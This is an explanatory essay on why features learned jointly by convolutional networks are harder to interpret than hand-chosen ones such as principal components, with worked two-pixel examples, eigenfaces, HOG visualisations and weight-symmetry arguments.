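# Why features learned jointly by a convolutional network are harder to interpret than hand-chosen features such as principal components

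## Two ways to build an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "container ship". Engineers build one by collecting pictures, having people label them, and adjusting the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. People who depend on a classifier often want to know what in the picture led to a given answer, and this is easier to find out with some designs than with others. In an older design, an engineer decides in advance which quantities the program will compute from the picture. Convolutional neural networks, which took over most image work in the 2010s, instead learn these quantities during training, and the learned quantities have a reputation for being hard to interpret.

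Handwritten digits are a convenient small example. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) introduced MNIST, a collection of 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which a program reads as a list of 784 numbers. The label is the digit the writer meant. A feature is a number that the program computes from the image and passes to a later step. Two examples are the total amount of ink and the ink in the top half minus the ink in the bottom half. The classifier, in the narrow sense, is the last step, which turns the features into a predicted label. With total ink as its only feature, it could separate many ones from many eights but would be nearly useless otherwise.

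The system is fitted without the test images, so its errors on them estimate how well it will do in use. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the test images differ from those the system later classifies. US Census Bureau employees wrote some of the MNIST digits and high-school students wrote others. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups because the employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise.

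### The same formula, fitted differently

Each image *x* has a correct label *y*. A feature map *g* turns the image into a list of features, *g*(*x*), and a classifier *f* turns that list into a prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)). A loss function *L* measures how wrong the prediction is.

In a two-stage pipeline the engineer settles *g* first, by a rule that takes no account of *f*. Only then does the fitting start, and it changes *f* alone:

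- fix *g*; then choose *f* to minimise the sum of *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) over the training images.

LeCun and colleagues describe this as the traditional way to recognise patterns. Most of the design effort and task knowledge goes into the feature extractor, which is often built entirely by hand, while the classifier is general-purpose. They saw this as a drawback because accuracy depends largely on the designer's skill at thinking up features, and the designer has to start again for each new problem. One of the systems they tested on MNIST reduces each image to 40 principal components (roughly, its positions along the 40 directions in which the training images vary most) and fits a classifier to those numbers and their products.

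Joint training minimises the same sum, but over both parts at once:

- choose *f* and *g* together to minimise the sum of *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) over the training images.

Here no one specifies the features. Training starts from random weights, computes the loss on some examples, and uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Backpropagation makes this calculation practical in a system with many layers. It starts at the output and applies the chain rule backwards, one layer at a time, so every correction to *g* depends on the current *f*.

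LeNet-5, the convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues trained in this way, misread 0.95 percent of the test digits, while the system with 40 principal components misread 3.3 percent. The two systems differ in more than their training procedure, so the whole gap in accuracy cannot be attributed to joint training, and neither can every difference in interpretability.

### How a convolutional network works

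A convolutional network computes *g* by repeating a few simple operations, and its last layer serves as *f*.

The basic operation is to slide a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position the program multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the results. The outputs form a new grid called a feature map. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a small example. The image is 6 pixels high and 8 wide, white (1) at the sides and black (0) in the middle four columns. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, so it subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. Its output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere, because this filter responds only to vertical edges.

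A person wrote that filter, and the same chapter then recovers it from data. Starting from two random weights, the program reaches roughly 1.04 and −0.93 after ten rounds of correction. The learned filter resembles the designed one, but this task was easier than real training because the program could compare its output with the correct edge map. In a jointly trained classifier, the only target is the label for the final output, and the data don't specify what any individual filter should compute.

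The first layer of LeNet-5 has six filters. Each covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and has 25 weights plus a constant, so the layer has 156 adjustable numbers. A filter keeps the same weights at every position because a detector that is useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in the others.

Each filter output then passes through a fixed function called a nonlinearity. LeNet-5 uses an S-shaped curve that flattens large values. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinearity, any number of filter layers would amount to one large weighted sum.

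Pooling then shrinks the map. LeNet-5 averages each 2 by 2 block of values, which halves the height and width, and other networks keep the largest value in each block. The loss of exact positions is intentional. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a seven, which can be identified from the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down, even though their exact positions vary from writer to writer.

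The next layer applies new filters to the pooled maps. LeNet-5 has 16 filters at this stage, and each combines three or more of the six pooled maps. Their weights multiply the outputs of earlier filters, after a nonlinearity and an averaging step, instead of pixels, so plotting the weights no longer shows a pattern in the image.

After a few rounds of this, the network has a list of features. The last layer usually computes one weighted sum of them per label, and the network picks the label with the largest sum. LeNet-5 is unusual because its designers assigned a meaning to each of the 84 features in its last hidden layer. They drew a stylised 7-by-12 picture of each character, kept those pictures fixed (at least initially), and trained the layers below to produce 84 numbers matching the picture of the correct digit, so each feature is meant to represent one pixel. In most later networks,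 the weights of the last layer are learned too, and its inputs have no assigned meaning.

### From designed features to learned ones

For two decades after the first convolutional networks, most of computer vision kept using the two-stage pipeline, whose best-known features were SIFT and HOG. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, designed SIFT to match different views of the same object or scene, using features that stay the same when the image is resized or rotated. HOG stands for "histogram of oriented gradients", where a gradient is a change in brightness from one pixel to the next.

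Both resemble a layer of a convolutional network more than the labels "designed" and "learned" suggest. The textbook chapter *Edge histogram based features* builds a simplified version of the idea behind them. It applies eight 3 by 3 filters, each tuned to edges at a different angle, sets the negative outputs to zero, and adds up the rest. That gives eight numbers per image, one for the amount of edge in each direction. Eight numbers are too few even for toy shapes, since a circle and a star get identical values, so the next version divides the image into small patches and computes the eight sums for each patch. A small neural network using these features reached about 96.5 percent accuracy on MNIST digits, compared with about 94.8 percent using raw pixels. The steps are filtering, ReLU and pooling, as in a convolutional network. *Image and Video Understanding*, a set of lecture slides by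 Feichtenhofer and Pinz, summarises SIFT in nearly the same way, with a final step that rescales the list of numbers to a standard length. In the designed version, however, a person chose the weights and stopped after one layer.

The change came with the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. According to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the 2010 winner combined SIFT and another designed feature with a separately fitted classifier. The 2012 winner, a convolutional network now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The vast majority of entries used convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014.

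AlexNet was essentially a much larger LeNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* attributes the timing to a training set of more than a million labelled photographs, graphics processors fast enough to train on it in days, and better training methods, including ReLU. The chapter also shows the 96 filters AlexNet's first layer learned: fine stripes, blobs of contrasting colour, and edge detectors at various angles, which resemble those in HOG.

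The deeper layers were harder to understand. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) pointed out that SIFT and HOG can be understood intuitively as counts of edges in different directions, arranged in blocks, whereas researchers understood little about what the layers of a convolutional network encode. Convolutional networks were then about to replace SIFT and HOG.

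### What "hand-chosen" covers

Principal components are both learned and hand-chosen. A computer derives their weights from the training images, so different images would give different weights. But a person chose the rule that defines each component as the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier components. The labels and the classifier don't affect the result.

| Feature | Hand-chosen: a person chose the rule that defines it | Learned: its weights come from data | Jointly learned: its weights come from reducing the classifier's error |
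|---|---|---|---|
| HOG feature | yes | no | no |
| Principal component | yes | yes | no |
| Unit in a convolutional network | no | yes | yes |

People choose the rules for a convolutional network too, since they pick the number of layers, the loss and the training method. Those choices describe what the whole system should achieve but leave open what any single unit will measure.

Jointly learned features can also be used in a two-stage pipeline. In some of their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, froze it, and fitted a new classifier to its features for a different set of images. In this new system, *g* is fixed before *f*, as with HOG, but the features are no easier to interpret than before.

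### What "interpretable" means

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person could take its input and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Both of the MNIST systems above are too large for this. The polynomial system has almost 40,000 weights, made up of 784 for each of the 40 principal components and 821 for each of the ten digits. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters.

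Decomposability means that each part of a model, whether an input, parameter or calculation, has an intuitive explanation. A HOG feature fits this definition well because "the amount of diagonal edge in this patch" describes it completely. Lipton adds that a model made of simple parts can still be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

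Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model will reach a single best solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. He thought this was the only sense in which linear models were uncontroversially more interpretable. He was sceptical about the other two senses because linear models often need heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, while the network starts from inputs that people can at least look at.

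Lipton treats explanations produced after training, such as pictures of what a unit responds to, as a separate category. These explanations can be informative without showing how the model works, but they can also be plausible but wrong.

Most complaints about the features of convolutional networks concern decomposability, the ability to explain each feature on its own. For example, someone looks at a unit in a middle layer and cannot say what it measures. This difficulty may arise because the network learned the features jointly with its classifier, or because of the depth, size and nonlinearity that usually come with joint training.

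## What a principal component can and cannot tell you

A principal component is a weighted sum of the pixels and involves no joint training, depth or nonlinearity. If people find one hard to interpret, something other than these must be the cause.

### How a computer finds the components

Suppose a camera has two pixels, side by side, and takes four pictures. The pixel values are 13 and 13 in the first picture, 7 and 7 in the second, 11 and 9 in the third, and 9 and 11 in the fourth. Each pixel averages 10.

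The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each pixel's average. This leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The next step is to compute the covariance matrix *S*, a table with one row and one column per pixel. The diagonal holds each pixel's variance, which is the average of its squared deviations. Here that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5 for both pixels. The other entries hold the covariance, which is the average product of the two pixels' deviations. Here that is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4, which is positive because the pixels tend to be bright together. So *S* has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

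The computer then finds the weighted sum of the pixels that varies most. The squares of the two weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights alone could increase the variance. With weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, the variance of the sum is 5 + 8*a*₁*a*₂. It reaches its maximum of 9 when both weights are 1/√2, or about 0.71. The first component is therefore the sum of the two pixels, or overall brightness. The second must be at right angles to the first, which leaves only the difference between the pixels, or contrast, with a variance of 1. The two variances add up to 10, the same total as the original pixel variances, so brightness accounts for 90 percent of the total.

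With thousands of pixels, the same search needs some calculus. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, maximise the variance *a*ᵀ*Sa* under the condition *a*ᵀ*a* = 1, using a Lagrange multiplier λ, and get *Sa* = λ*a*. A list of weights *a* that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of *S*, which means that multiplying it by *S* only scales it by λ, its eigenvalue. In the example, *S* turns (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The eigenvalue is also the component's variance, so the computer can keep the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

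The last step is projection. For each picture, the program multiplies each centred pixel by the component's weight for that pixel and adds up the results. The sum is the picture's score on that component, and these scores are the features that go to the classifier.

| Picture | Centred pixels | Brightness score | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13 | 3, 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| 7, 7 | −3, −3 | −4.24 | 0 |
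| 11, 9 | 1, −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 9, 11 | −1, 1 | 0 | −1.41 |

The brightness score alone is enough to rebuild the first two pictures exactly, but the other two both come back as 10, 10. No other single weighted sum would do better on average. Shlens (2014) notes in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* that the first few components give the smallest mean squared error possible with that many weighted sums.

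### What anyone can check

Because a component is linear, raising one pixel by 1 always changes the score by that pixel's weight, whatever the rest of the picture contains. The weights therefore describe the feature completely, and since there is one per pixel, they can be displayed as an image. The eigenvalue gives how much of the variance the component accounts for, and the rule for choosing components can be stated in one sentence.

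The result is also reproducible, apart from its sign, as long as the eigenvalues differ. Shlens describes the answer as "unique and independent of the user", since there is nothing to tune. The sign is arbitrary because the weights (−0.71, −0.71) satisfy the equation as well as (0.71, 0.71) do, so one program may report brightness where another reports darkness. If the two pixels were uncorrelated and both had variance 5, the eigenvalues would be equal. Every direction would then have variance 5, and any two directions at right angles could be the components. When two eigenvalues are close but not equal, a slightly different sample of pictures can change the components' directions a lot.

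People can sometimes name what a principal component measures. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component accounts for 78.8 percent of the variance and all its weights have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second accounts for 16.7 percent and contrasts the three length measurements with the six of height and width, so it measures shape. A plot of the two scores shows a compact cluster, thought to be one species, and a looser group that probably belongs to a related animal.

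That reading depended on having nine variables, each with a name. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that with many more variables, the first few components often give substantial weight to a large number of them, which makes the components hard to interpret. An image has thousands of variables, and one such as "the pixel in row 40, column 71" means very little by itself.

### Eigenfaces

Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, applied the method to photographs of faces. Much earlier work had measured nameable features, such as the eyes, nose, mouth and head outline, and Turk and Pentland thought programs built this way were often fragile. They wanted to capture the variation among faces "independent of any judgment of features". People still chose the rule for computing the features, but no longer chose what the features would measure. In this respect, eigenfaces were a move away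 from hand-chosen features.

Each training set contained one picture of each of 16 people. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 16,384 numbers, so the covariance matrix of the pixels would be 16,384 by 16,384, which was too large to work with. But 16 pictures can differ from their average in at most 15 independent ways, so at most 15 components have any variance. Turk and Pentland found these components from a 16 by 16 matrix that compares the pictures with one another, and kept the first seven.

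Displayed as an image, each component, or eigenface, looks like a ghostly face. It is plain grey where the training faces agree and lighter or darker where they differ. To recognise someone, the program computes the new picture's seven scores and finds the known person whose stored scores are nearest. It also checks how much of the picture the seven eigenfaces fail to reproduce. This check is needed because seven scores cannot determine 16,384 pixel values, so many images that look nothing like a face have the same scores as a real one.

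Turk and Pentland tested the system on about 2,500 pictures of the same 16 people. On average, it identified 96 percent correctly when the lighting differed from the training pictures, 85 percent when the head's tilt differed, and 64 percent when its size differed. Accuracy was lowest for changes in size because a component's weights belong to fixed positions in the image, and a smaller head moves the mouth and eyes to positions with different weights.

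So we can use the rule to explain a failure of the whole system, but a single eigenface is harder to explain. Turk and Pentland say that eigenfaces do not necessarily correspond to features such as eyes, ears and noses. Every pixel can contribute to an eigenface, including those outside the face, and in their experiments the system relied significantly on the background to classify people. They proposed fading out the edges of each picture to reduce the background's effect.

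Anyone who displays an eigenface can see whether it puts weight on the background, and that is a real advantage. But suppose an eigenface is light at the forehead and dark along the jaw. It might reflect hairstyle, light from above or the tilt of the head, or a mixture of them. The picture of the weights shows where the pixels vary together and leaves open what made them do so. (Lighting often dominates the first few eigenfaces, and some later systems dropped them for that reason.)

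### Why directions at right angles need not be separate causes

The two-pixel camera shows how causes get mixed. Suppose two lamps light the scene, and their brightness varies independently, each with variance 1. When the left lamp brightens by one unit, the left pixel rises by 2 and the right pixel by 1. When the right lamp brightens by one unit, the left pixel rises by 1 and the right pixel by 2. Each pixel then has variance 2² + 1² = 5, and their covariance is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4.

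This is the same covariance matrix as before, so the components are again the sum and the difference. The brightness component now measures the combined output of the lamps, and the contrast component measures the left lamp minus the right. Neither corresponds to a single lamp. The lamps' effects on the pixels, (2, 1) and (1, 2), are about 37 degrees apart, while components must be 90 degrees apart.

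No analysis of the covariance matrix alone could recover the lamps, because a room with different causes could produce the same matrix. That room might have one dimmer that changes both pixels equally and another that shifts light from one pixel to the other. There, the components would match the causes perfectly. Telling the two rooms apart requires information beyond the components and their variances.

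*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) states that, in general, principal component analysis can identify the original factors only if they are uncorrelated and their directions are at right angles. Independent component analysis instead looks for scores that are statistically independent, which is a stronger requirement than being uncorrelated. It could separate the two lamps in many cases, but it would fail if their brightnesses were normally distributed, and it is not guaranteed to work if the lamps vary together. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the right-angle requirement causes the same problem when researchers apply principal component analysis to a network's internal activations.

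Astronomers face this problem when they study the chemical make-up of stars. *Principal Component Analysis on Chemical Abundances Spaces* (2011) describes a case with three elements and two mechanisms that produce them. The first component has roughly equal weights on all three elements and represents the first mechanism. The second component represents the second mechanism but has some weight on an element that this mechanism does not make. A person who read the weights literally would wrongly conclude that the second mechanism produces that element.

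Some causes do not correspond to any straight direction. Shlens gives the example of a person riding a Ferris wheel, whose position depends only on the angle of the wheel. Principal component analysis returns two components, because a circle extends in two directions. If the wheel turns steadily, the data vary equally in every direction in the plane of the wheel, so the two components are not unique.

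In *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) tested how often components match real causes by using simulations, where the causes are known. They generated 100 measurements from two, five or ten hidden sources and ran the analysis. They counted a component as a match if its link to one source was clearly stronger than its link to any other source, and stronger than any other component's link to that source. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of several thousand settings.

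When the sources were uncorrelated and differed in importance, and the measurements were linear mixtures of them with weights that averaged zero, the components matched the sources nearly every time, even with ten sources. Across all settings, the match rate was 45 percent for uncorrelated sources and 30 percent for correlated ones. The overall rate fell from 58 percent with two sources to 20 percent with ten. These averages depend on which settings the researchers included, so they do not estimate the rate for photographs, but they show how much the result depends on facts that an analyst usually cannot check.

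In the simulations, neither explaining a large share of the variance nor reappearing in a fresh sample reliably showed that a component matched a source. In 41 percent of the settings, the first component, which explains the most variance, matched less often than the second. In 69 settings, the first matched less than 10 percent of the time and the second more than 90 percent. Every source in those 69 settings had only positive weights, as the lamps do in the two-pixel example. Components reappear in fresh samples because the calculation gives similar results whenever the covariances are similar, whether or not those results match a source.

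### Units and labels

Components also change with the units of measurement. Suppose the scene stays the same but the left pixel's values are ten times as large as before. Its variance becomes 500 and the covariance becomes 40, while the right pixel's variance remains 5. The first component now has weights of about 0.997 and 0.080, so it is almost entirely the left pixel, and it accounts for 99.6 percent of the variance.

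The usual remedy is to standardise the data by dividing each variable by its standard deviation before the analysis. In the example, this brings back the sum and the difference, with 90 and 10 percent of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that, in general, the components of standardised data differ from the original ones and are not directly related to them. Pixels normally share a unit, so an engineer can leave them unstandardised. Standardising them would give the same variance to a pixel near the edge, which hardly ever changes, as to one in the middle. Either way, a person has made a choice that affects every component, and that choice is easy to overlook when someone describes the method as automatic.

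The calculation does not use the labels, so the first component may not be the most useful one for a task. Suppose the task for the two-pixel camera is to say which pixel is brighter. The third and fourth pictures have opposite labels, but both have a brightness score of 0. A classifier that receives only the first component cannot tell them apart, even though that component holds 90 percent of the variance. The second component holds the other 10 percent and directly shows which pixel is brighter.

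Principal component analysis assumes that large variance marks important structure, which Shlens calls a strong and sometimes incorrect assumption. Engineers usually guard against this by keeping many components, as LeCun and colleagues did when they kept 40 for handwritten digits. This helps accuracy but leaves more components to interpret, and the later ones tend to be less obvious.

### Making components easier to read

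*Orthogonal simple component analysis* (2011) calls the interpretation of principal components a longstanding problem in applied statistics. It proposes looking for directions that are close to the components, still at right angles to each other, and have small whole numbers as weights. "The first variable plus the second minus twice the third" is easier to read than a list of decimals.

The oldest approach is rotation. The analyst keeps the first few components and turns them together, within the space they span, until the weights look simpler. The widely used varimax rule favours weights that are either large or close to zero. Rotation preserves the total variance of the kept components but spreads it more evenly among them. In the two-pixel example, turning both components by 45 degrees gives back the original pixels, each with variance 5. Their weights are as simple as possible, but the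 pixels are correlated again, so the analysis has achieved nothing. Jolliffe and Cadima add that the analyst has to choose among many rotation rules, and that keeping one more component can make the rotated ones look quite different.

Sparse methods instead limit the total size of the weights, which forces many of them to exactly zero. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate this with winter air pressure at 1,008 points across the Northern Hemisphere. The first ordinary component describes a north–south pressure difference in the Atlantic and, to a lesser extent, in the Pacific, and accounts for 21 percent of the variance. The sparse version has zero weight at many points and describes the Atlantic pattern alone. It accounts for 17 percent of the variance, a reduction many people would accept to get a component they can name.

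However, a simpler component is not necessarily closer to a real cause. In the simulations by Hope and colleagues, rotation made no significant difference overall. When the sources were correlated, though, a form of rotation that doesn't keep components at right angles raised the match rate from 21 to 35 percent. An analyst would have to know that the sources were correlated to know that rotation was the better choice.

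### Surprises in HOG features

With HOG features, people chose the weights as well as the rule. If knowing how a feature is computed were enough to understand it, these features should rarely surprise the people who use them.

In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) investigated why an object detector had mistakenly given a patch of sea water a high score as a car. The detector combined HOG features with a linear classifier, so they built a tool, nicknamed HOGgles, that turns HOG features back into pictures. The tool learns a set of small picture elements from millions of image patches, each element paired with its equivalent in HOG features. Given the features of a new patch, it finds a weighted sum of a few HOG elements that reproduces them, then adds up the matching picture elements with the same weights.

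The reconstruction of the patch of water looked like a car. High-scoring false alarms for people and chairs also made no sense in the original photographs but looked right in the reconstructions. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not correct these errors, because the features themselves had made the patches look alike. Another photograph showed a man standing in a dark room. Because HOG amplifies weak edges, the reconstruction showed a wall, a lamp post and a chair behind him that people normally can't see in the photograph.

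The reconstructions are partly guesswork, because many images share the same HOG features and the program fills in the missing detail with what it learned from other photographs. One version often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not explicitly record colour. Some of the car in the water may also have come from the program, so the pictures are weaker evidence about any one error than they first seem.

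Vondrick and colleagues got more telling evidence by asking people to sort image patches into 20 categories without seeing the photographs. Random guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Some participants saw the standard HOG diagram, which draws the strength of the edges at each angle as small strokes. With this diagram, online workers got 19 percent right and PhD students in computer vision at MIT got 23 percent. Online workers who saw the reconstructions instead got 38 percent.

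The students knew what each stroke stood for but still recognised fewer than a quarter of the objects. Although HOG features are decomposable in Lipton's sense, experts usually could not say what a whole set of them represented.

Principal components are easier to understand than the units of a trained network, but only in a limited way. An engineer can state the rule that produced a component, compute it again and trace any score back to the pixels. The engineer still needs knowledge of the scene, which neither the rule nor the weights supply, to tell whether the score reflects a lamp, a hairstyle or the wall behind someone's head.

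## How joint training fits features to one task and one classifier

Unlike principal components, jointly learned features depend on the labels, because the classifier affects every update to the features during training. A network with one feature and one classifier weight is small enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

The two-pixel camera takes four new pictures, with brightness scores of 3 or −3 and contrast scores of 1 or −1 in every combination. The variances are still 9 and 1, so the first principal component is still brightness. The label *y* equals the contrast score, which is 1 when the left pixel is brighter and −1 when the right one is. Brightness is independent of the label, so the first component is again useless for this task.

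The network computes a single feature, *w*ᵀ*x*, where *x* holds a picture's brightness and contrast scores and *w* holds one weight for each. The classifier multiplies this feature by a weight *v*, so the prediction is *v*·*w*ᵀ*x*. The loss is half the squared error, ½(*y* − *v*·*w*ᵀ*x*)². (Raw pixels would lead to the same result, since the scores describe the same picture along rotated axes.)

By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to *w* is −(*y* − *v*·*w*ᵀ*x*)·*v*·*x*. Training moves *w* in the opposite direction, so the step for one picture is proportional to

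(*y* − *v*·*w*ᵀ*x*) · *v* · *x*

The bracket is the current error, *x* is the picture, and *v* belongs to the classifier. This last term scales every correction to the feature, and its sign determines the correction's direction.

Suppose training starts from *w* = (0.1, 0.1) and *v* = 0.5. Averaged over the four pictures, the product of label and brightness is 0 and the product of label and contrast is 1. The average step is therefore:

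- for the brightness weight, 0.5 × (0 − 0.5 × 9 × 0.1) = −0.225
- for the contrast weight, 0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.1) = 0.475

Training removes brightness from the feature and adds contrast. The 9 in the first line is the variance of brightness. Because brightness varies so much, even a small weight on it adds a lot of error to the prediction, so the correction is large. The same high variance that puts brightness first in principal component analysis therefore makes joint training remove it quickly. With small steps, training ends near *w* = (0, 0.94) and *v* = 1.06, and the prediction then equals the label.

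Other starting points and other labels give other features from the same four pictures. In every row below, *w* starts at (0.1, 0.1).

| Label | Starting *v* | Average step for *w* (brightness, contrast) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.5 | (−0.225, 0.475) |
| Contrast | −0.5 | (−0.225, −0.525) |
| Contrast | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Sign of brightness | 0.5 | (1.275, −0.025) |

With *v* = −0.5, the feature becomes right minus left instead of left minus right, and the negative classifier weight reverses the sign again. The two networks therefore make identical predictions from opposite features. The features differ only because *v* started at a different random value. With *v* = 0, the feature does not change on the first step, however large the error. If the label depends on brightness, training moves the feature toward measuring brightness.

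A real network has many features, each with its own classifier weight in place of *v*. The features are all trained on the same error, so what one feature learns depends on how much of the label the others already predict. For a feature several layers below the classifier, the combined effect of the layers above it replaces *v*.

### How far the features move

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, derive the same kind of step for a linear network with several features. They point out that it changes a feature only along directions that the training images cover. If all the two-pixel training pictures had a brightness score of 0, the brightness weight would stay at 0.1 throughout training. The finished feature would measure contrast with some brightness mixed in. The brightness part would be left over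 from the random start, but someone inspecting the feature might look for a reason for it.

Kumar and colleagues also studied what happens when an engineer attaches a new classifier with random weights to a network with good features and trains both together. The features immediately start changing to suit a classifier that has not yet learned anything useful. When they first fitted the classifier with the features frozen, and only then trained both, the features changed 10 to 100 times less, which is a measure of the influence of *v* on *w* in deep networks.

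Training does not always change features much. In a very large network, tiny changes to many weights can add up to the right output. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call training that changes the features substantially the rich regime. *Get rich quick* (2024) examines how the starting weights determine which regime occurs. In a two-layer linear network, layers with weights of similar size lead to rich training, while very unequal sizes tend to produce lazy training. With nonlinearities, unequal sizes can lead to either. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) adds that the lazy regime doesn't fully account for how well ordinary networks perform on new data. So the two-pixel calculation gives the direction in which the labels change a feature, but the size of the change depends on choices that engineers rarely make with interpretation in mind.

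### Different features, same outputs

Suppose the two-pixel network has two features instead of one, brightness and contrast, with classifier weights of 0 and 1, so that the output is the contrast. Replacing the features with their sum and their difference (brightness minus contrast), and changing the classifier weights to ½ and −½, gives the same output.

| | Features | Classifier weights | Output |
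|---|---|---|---|
| Before | brightness; contrast | 0; 1 | contrast |
| After | brightness + contrast; brightness − contrast | ½; −½ | contrast |

The output for every picture is unchanged. Apart from a factor of √2, the new features are the left pixel and the right pixel, and the classifier subtracts one from the other.

More generally, let *W*₁ be the table of weights that computes the features and *W*₂ the one that computes the outputs, so that the network returns *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Let *Q* be any invertible matrix, meaning one that mixes the features in a way another matrix, *Q*⁻¹, can undo. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because *Q*⁻¹*Q* cancels and *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

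The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it is the same for any two mixes of the features that give the same outputs. An engineer could also re-mix principal components and adjust a linear classifier to match, but the rule for choosing components fixes one mix before the classifier exists. Joint training has no such rule. The features of linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input without labels, can be re-mixed in the same way, so this freedom does not come from labels.

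The example also shows that reading one feature alone can mislead. The feature "brightness + contrast" has a correlation of 0.95 with brightness and only 0.32 with contrast, so someone who studied it in isolation would reasonably conclude that the network classifies pictures by brightness. The feature does mostly track brightness, but the network does not classify by it, because the brightness in the two features cancels when the classifier subtracts them. To learn what the network does, one has to read the features and the classifier weights together. This is easy in a linear network, where the product *W*₂*W*₁ gives the effect of each pixel on the output. Re-mixing changes the features but not this product, so only the features are hard to interpret.

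Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way a two-layer linear network can solve a task perfectly. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden features, plotted as points, outline an elephant.

They found that neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs rules out such solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does, because it favours solutions with small weights and small feature values. In these solutions, the data fully determine how similar the network's representations of any two inputs are. In the two-pixel example, the smallest possible weights would remove brightness from both features.

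Even so, the individual features remain undetermined. A solution with the smallest possible weights can still be rotated or reflected, which changes what every feature measures but not how similar the inputs are to each other. Researchers can therefore learn something about the task by comparing the whole sets of features in two such networks, but they have no reason to expect feature 17 in one to resemble feature 17 in the other. Designers can limit this ambiguity by training a feature to match a named concept as well as to help predict the label.

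Braun and colleagues describe which solutions exist, but not which ones training will find. Ordinary training from small random weights seems to favour economical solutions, so it is unlikely to produce one like the elephant by chance.

### What nonlinearities rule out

Convolutional networks apply a nonlinearity between layers, which removes most of the freedom to re-mix features. For example, two ReLU units that receive either (1, −1) or (1, −3) output (1, 0) in both cases, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each pair is re-mixed into its sum and difference before the ReLU, the pairs become (0, 2) and (−2, 4), and the outputs are (0, 2) and (0, 4). To restore the original result, a matrix in the next layer would have to turn both outputs into (1, 0). No matrix can do this, because (0, 4) is twice (0, 2), and doubling a matrix's input doubles its output.

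Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, calculated which re-mixings each nonlinearity allows.

| Nonlinearity | Re-mixings that a later layer can undo |
|---|---|
| None | any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Logistic S-curve | reordering the units |

Reordering or rescaling units doesn't make them harder to interpret. A unit that responds to vertical edges still does so if it moves to another position in the list or its values double. Individual units therefore have a special status in a ReLU network that they lack in a linear network, and Godfrey and colleagues suggest that this may justify the common practice of studying units one at a time.

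They tested the idea on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They re-mixed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. The later layers recovered much more of the accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In another test, they counted how many units in a larger network, ResNet-50, matched a concept that people can name. Rotating the features lowered this count in the ordinary network, but in a version without a ReLU at the point of measurement, rotated features were about as easy to name as the original units.

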